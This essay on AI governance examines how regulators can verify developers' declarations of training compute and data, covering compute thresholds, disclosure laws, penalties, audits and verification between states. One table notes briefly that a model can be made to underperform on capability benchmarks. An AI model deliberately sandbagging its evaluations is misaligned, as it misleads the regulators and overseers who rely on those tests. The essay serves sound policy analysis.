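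They also worry that a developer might stop training just below the threshold to avoid regulation, and sell a model that makes more mistakes than it would have with further training. That seems unlikely at the frontier, where staying under 10^25 FLOP would mean using less than a tenth of the compute that competitors use. A smaller company whose model would only just pass the threshold might be tempted.

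Erben and colleagues defend compute thresholds but concede that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning and by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers. The training total excludes compute used to answer customers. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 50 attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. A customer who pays for 200 attempts has a 98 per cent chance of getting a correct solution, although the model's declared compute has not changed.

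Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was more capable, so a regulator who used compute to rank the two models by capability would have put them in the wrong order.

### The defence of compute as a first filter

A compute threshold used as a filter only has to catch the models that deserve a closer look, not rank them correctly. Erben and colleagues would set the threshold to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models and let the Commission handle exceptions through its power to designate models on other grounds. On that view, GPT-5 would be a problem only if its compute had fallen below the threshold, and the fact that it used less compute than GPT-4.5 does not show this.

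The case for leaving out the compute used for reasoning is weaker. It is based on the expectation that companies further down the supply chain will decide how much to use. But a developer that sells a chatbot with a long-reasoning mode makes that decision itself. The regulator should at least test such a model at its longest reasoning setting.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Ansari cites a finding that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, or roughly quadrupled every year. According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26. They would prefer that a permanent body keep it under continuous review, because developers could plan around fixed review dates.

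The argument for using compute as a filter does not fully justify how the EU uses its threshold, because a rough measure is easier to defend when a mistake leads only to closer review. Passing 10^25 FLOP puts a model on the AI Office's list, but it also imposes duties that the developer must follow even while contesting them.

### Capability tests and rules based on the company

| Trigger | When a regulator could know it | Main weakness |
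|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the main run | Misses capable models that took little compute |
| Training cost | Roughly, before the main run | No agreed list of which costs to include |
| Benchmark scores | Once the model exists | A developer can make a model underperform |
| Company revenue | Every year | Misses a rich start-up with few customers |
| How people use the system | Once someone deploys it | Gives no warning before release |

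Benchmark scores measure capability directly, which answers the main complaint against compute. But Erben and colleagues note that scores change with the wording of the prompt, and that the model a regulator tests may differ from the one customers use. They suggest combining many benchmarks so that a developer cannot change the result by manipulating one. Tests cannot replace a filter that works before training, but they are better evidence for deciding what a developer must do afterwards.

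A cost threshold would work much like a compute threshold, except that the amount of compute it corresponds to would grow as computing gets cheaper. Erben and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year. At that rate, if $7 million buys 10^25 FLOP now, it will buy about 4.5 × 10^25 in five years. They count this growth as a drawback, but it would help a threshold used as a filter keep up with frontier models.

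Rules based on the company can cover everything it develops, which avoids arguments about whether an updated model is a new one. Accountants and tax officials already check revenue, so a false figure is easier to discover. However, the American state laws use revenue only in addition to compute, and a company can build a dangerous model before it earns much.

Colorado's 2024 law instead covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or healthcare. That approach suits regulating discrimination by a hiring program, which can happen with any amount of compute, but it would not help an official who wants to know whether a new general-purpose model could assist a weapons maker.

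### Helping people pursue claims

If a developer wrongly declares that it trained only on licensed data, a novelist whose books it copied may never learn that she has a claim. She is unlikely to discover the false declaration by testing the model, but an employee could reveal it, or a court could order the developer to open its files.

A true declaration may not help her either. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, allege three fallacies in laws on data disclosure:

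- The "specification gap" lies between a law's aims and the information it requires.
- The "enforcement gap" lies between the duty on paper and what anyone does to make developers publish accurate information.
- The "impact gap" lies between publishing the information and changing what developers or the public do.

They illustrate the specification gap by matching each aim to the least disclosure that would serve it. The table simplifies part of their list.

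| What someone wants to know | Least disclosure needed | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training data include personal information? | A description of the data and how the developer collected it | A regulator with access to the dataset |
| Is my name or likeness in it? | A yes-or-no lookup | The person can see whether the model reveals it, but cannot prove it is absent |
| Is my book in it? | A yes-or-no lookup | Someone with access to the dataset |
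| Did the developer have licences? | A list of licences and permissions | Mostly data owners who complain |
| Does the data represent people fairly? | A large random sample, or all the data | An auditor who can examine it |

No current law requires developers to offer such lookups, according to Shen and colleagues. The novelist therefore faces a specification gap.

### What a lookup would involve

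Some rightsholders have gone to court for more than a description of the training data. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a US district court allowed data owners to inspect training data for unauthorised use of their work. With a legal right to a lookup, an author could ask whether the training data includes their work without having to sue first.

The answer would depend on what counts as a match. A novel of 130,000 tokens contains 2,600 passages of 50 tokens. A dataset that contains 12 of them probably includes reviews that quote the book, while one that contains 2,500 almost certainly includes the book itself. A yes or no would not distinguish these cases, so the developer should report how much of the text it found.

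Searching for exact wording can also miss a translation or a paraphrase. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models reproduced passages by combining other material, although the training data contained none of the original word sequences. A search that finds no match therefore does not settle whether the developer used the work in another form, and word-for-word output is slightly weaker evidence of copying than it appears.

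If a dataset contained personal data, the developer would have to check who was asking before answering a lookup. Otherwise, anyone could look up a name in a dataset of medical records, for example, and learn whether that person had been a patient.

### Developers' case on secrecy and burden

When California's legislature debated AB 2013, opponents argued that revealing training data would harm competition, that key terms were vague and that some requirements were not technically feasible. They also wanted the law to cover only high-risk systems. Shen and colleagues describe how legislators softened the text in response. They changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points in general ranges. In its lawsuit, xAI again argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets.

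A developer can reasonably keep its full list of datasets secret, but secrecy is a poor reason to refuse to tell an author whether her own book was used, because the answer would tell a rival very little. A competitor could learn more by asking about a million titles, so the developer would need to require proof of ownership and limit the number of requests.

The strength of the burden argument depends on the size of the company. The example developer's text takes up 32 terabytes, so storing it is cheap compared with training on it. Building a search tool and answering thousands of requests would cost more than storage, and the expense would burden a company with ten employees far more than OpenAI. Shen and colleagues also warn against rules that burden small companies without changing what large ones do.

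Developers also have reason to say little because an honest notice can give a rightsholder evidence to sue, and the penalties for a poor notice are lower than the possible cost of losing a copyright case. Shen and colleagues think developers may rationally choose not to comply. If so, raising the penalty for omissions might help rightsholders, but making the notice vaguer would not.

### Does disclosure change anything?

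American food labels show how a disclosure law can fail without enforcement. Shen and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration checked a random sample of products in 1994 and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal agencies later stopped random checks. AB 2013 starts from a weaker position because it names no agency to enforce it.

The first California notices were mostly brief. OpenAI listed general sources, such as public data and data from partners. Google published one statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and wrote that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the notices was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

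Google's wording carries little risk for the company, because a company that admits to everything in general terms is unlikely to be wrong. Similarly, when American food companies had to declare sesame, more of them reported it as an ingredient because they were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little.

The impact gap matters most for customers. Shen and colleagues note that someone who dislikes a developer's data practices may find that all its competitors do the same, and few people would read a full disclosure anyway. Neither problem matters to a novelist with a legal claim, who needs evidence about one book. But if the courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, proof that the developer used her book will not win the case.

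For this use, self-reported classes are enough to identify which companies to approach. To check for a particular work, there should be a search that an independent auditor can repeat. Full inspection is proportionate once there is a lawsuit, and a hash of the dataset published before training would help show that the developer has provided the dataset it trained on.

### Imposing costly duties

A developer that reports 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP takes on expensive duties, so the regulator has little reason to doubt that the model is above the threshold. A report of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP deserves more suspicion because it saves the developer money. Regulators should therefore focus their checks on developers that report compute just below a threshold.

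A false compute figure could lead an American investor to make a deal that US rules prohibit, because the investor probably has to rely on the Chinese company's word or its internal documents. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has prohibited certain investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or 10^24 if they used mainly biological sequence data, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. Investors must also notify the Treasury about certain deals involving systems above 10^23 FLOP.

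### Fining a developer for a false declaration

A regulator needs stronger evidence to fine a developer than to choose which models to examine, because a mistaken fine would punish an honest company. With a 30 per cent margin of error, an investigator's estimate of 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP would not prove that the example model had passed the threshold. Records showing that the developer generated 5 trillion synthetic tokens and deliberately left them out of its declaration would be much stronger evidence.

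Penalties for false information differ widely:

| Rule | False information covered | Maximum penalty | Does it reach compute or data claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Both |
| Illinois, disclosure statement | Identity, ownership and contact details | $1,000 a day | Neither is listed |
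| Illinois, false statements | Catastrophic risk and its management; a large developer's compliance with its own framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only as part of such a statement |
| California AB 2013 | No separate rule; the state's Unfair Competition Law probably applies | $2,500 per violation | Data only |

The Illinois details come from the engrossed bill, an official text from before final passage. Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the enacted law includes the larger penalties and the ban on false statements, with an exception for statements made in good faith. The engrossed bill lets the state agency that receives disclosure statements request more information, which could include a compute total.

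The maximum penalty for a company with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million in Europe and $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. At the optimistic prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, $1 million is less than 2 per cent of the cost of a run of 10^26 operations. The Californian penalty depends on how a court would count violations. It might impose $2,500 for one missing notice, or up to $2.5 billion if it counted a separate violation for each of a million Californian users.

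### What the new audits cover

Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Under the engrossed text, the auditor checks compliance with the part of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. That part does not require a developer to report its compute or training data, so the auditor has no general duty to check either.

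An audit can cover both training compute and training data if the developer has made promises about them. For example, if the developer promises in its framework to repeat its weapons tests whenever training compute grows fourfold, and to remove pathogen data before training, an auditor would need compute records to check the first promise and data records to check the second. The text gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result.

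The audit cannot catch a company that escapes the law by underreporting its compute, because only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor. A developer that used 1.16 × 10^26 operations but reported 9.6 × 10^25 would never have to hire one.

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to create a register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Auditors must be independent of the companies they examine and sign a statement that they followed the law's rules. The companion law, SB 813, directs the state to regulate organisations that assess the risks of AI models, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. CIO Dive reports that these organisations can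 also assess whether a model complies with state law.

These laws regulate auditors and do not appear to require any developer to hire one. In an MLex report (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum calls them a first step and expects more audit rules to follow. The definition of an audit in a 2026 analysis by the California State Assembly included checking an AI system against applicable state law. If the final definition is similar, an audit could cover data claims, because AB 2013 is such a law and an auditor could compare a developer's notice with its datasets. Compute would matter mainly if the auditor had to decide whether SB 53 applied.

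### Who else could expose a false figure?

Records from cloud companies could help regulators sooner than these audits. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the AI Office may struggle to compel their owners to hand over records. Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to request the records from their cloud providers and submit them as proof of compliance. An honest company near the threshold would have good reason to agree. The records would not reveal chips that the company owned or had rented elsewhere.

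Employees might know about those chips. EU whistleblower law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Illinois bill's special protections cover only staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents. An engineer who tracks chip-hours or a lawyer who buys data would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Competitors may also suspect a false compute figure, because they know how much compute a model of a given quality usually takes to train. American law lets a company sue a competitor over deceptive labels, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did with Coca-Cola. But Wilson Sonsini reports that the Illinois and New York frontier laws don't allow private lawsuits to enforce them, so a competitor would have to take its suspicions to the attorney general.

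Documents from the developer, its cloud providers and its staff are probably enough to support fines within one country. Most companies could not falsify all of these documents without taking a large legal risk, and waiting for chips that can sign a complete compute record would delay enforcement for years.

### Agreements between rival states

A state that limits its AI training under an agreement could fall behind a rival that cheats. It cannot fine the rival, and by the time it discovers the cheating, the rival may already have the model. Self-reports are therefore too weak to support a binding limit, but they still help inspectors. If a state declares 12 large data centres and inspectors find a thirteenth, they have found a violation without having to know what its chips were doing.

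Rival states need technical verification most, but Ansari concludes that the tools best suited to it (on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, and hardware that enforces limits) are the least mature. He also thinks time is short, because such controls are practical only while a few manufacturers make nearly all advanced chips, and developing the tools could take about as long as that concentration lasts.

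False alarms are more serious between rival governments. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training jobs with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperating data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to deceive it. Suppose similar software screens 1,000 jobs, 10 of which are secret training runs, and correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind. It would flag about 59 jobs, only 9 or 10 of which would be secret training runs. A domestic regulator could resolve the other 50 or so with letters and visits, but between rival governments they could become unfounded accusations.

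States could start with commitments that do less damage if one side lies, such as exchanging lists of data centres or giving notice of large training runs. Each could check the other's notices against satellite images and chip sales. A limit on training would need inspections inside the data centres and eventually reliable hardware.

Declarations about data are an even weaker basis for an agreement. A state could declare that none of its models had trained on dangerous pathogen data, but no inspector could show that the declaration was complete. Such data would be easy to hide, since two billion letters of viral genomes take up about 2 gigabytes and fit on a memory card. Controls on who can obtain the most dangerous data, which Bloomfield and colleagues propose for newly created data, would be easier for states to check than a promise about what went into a model.
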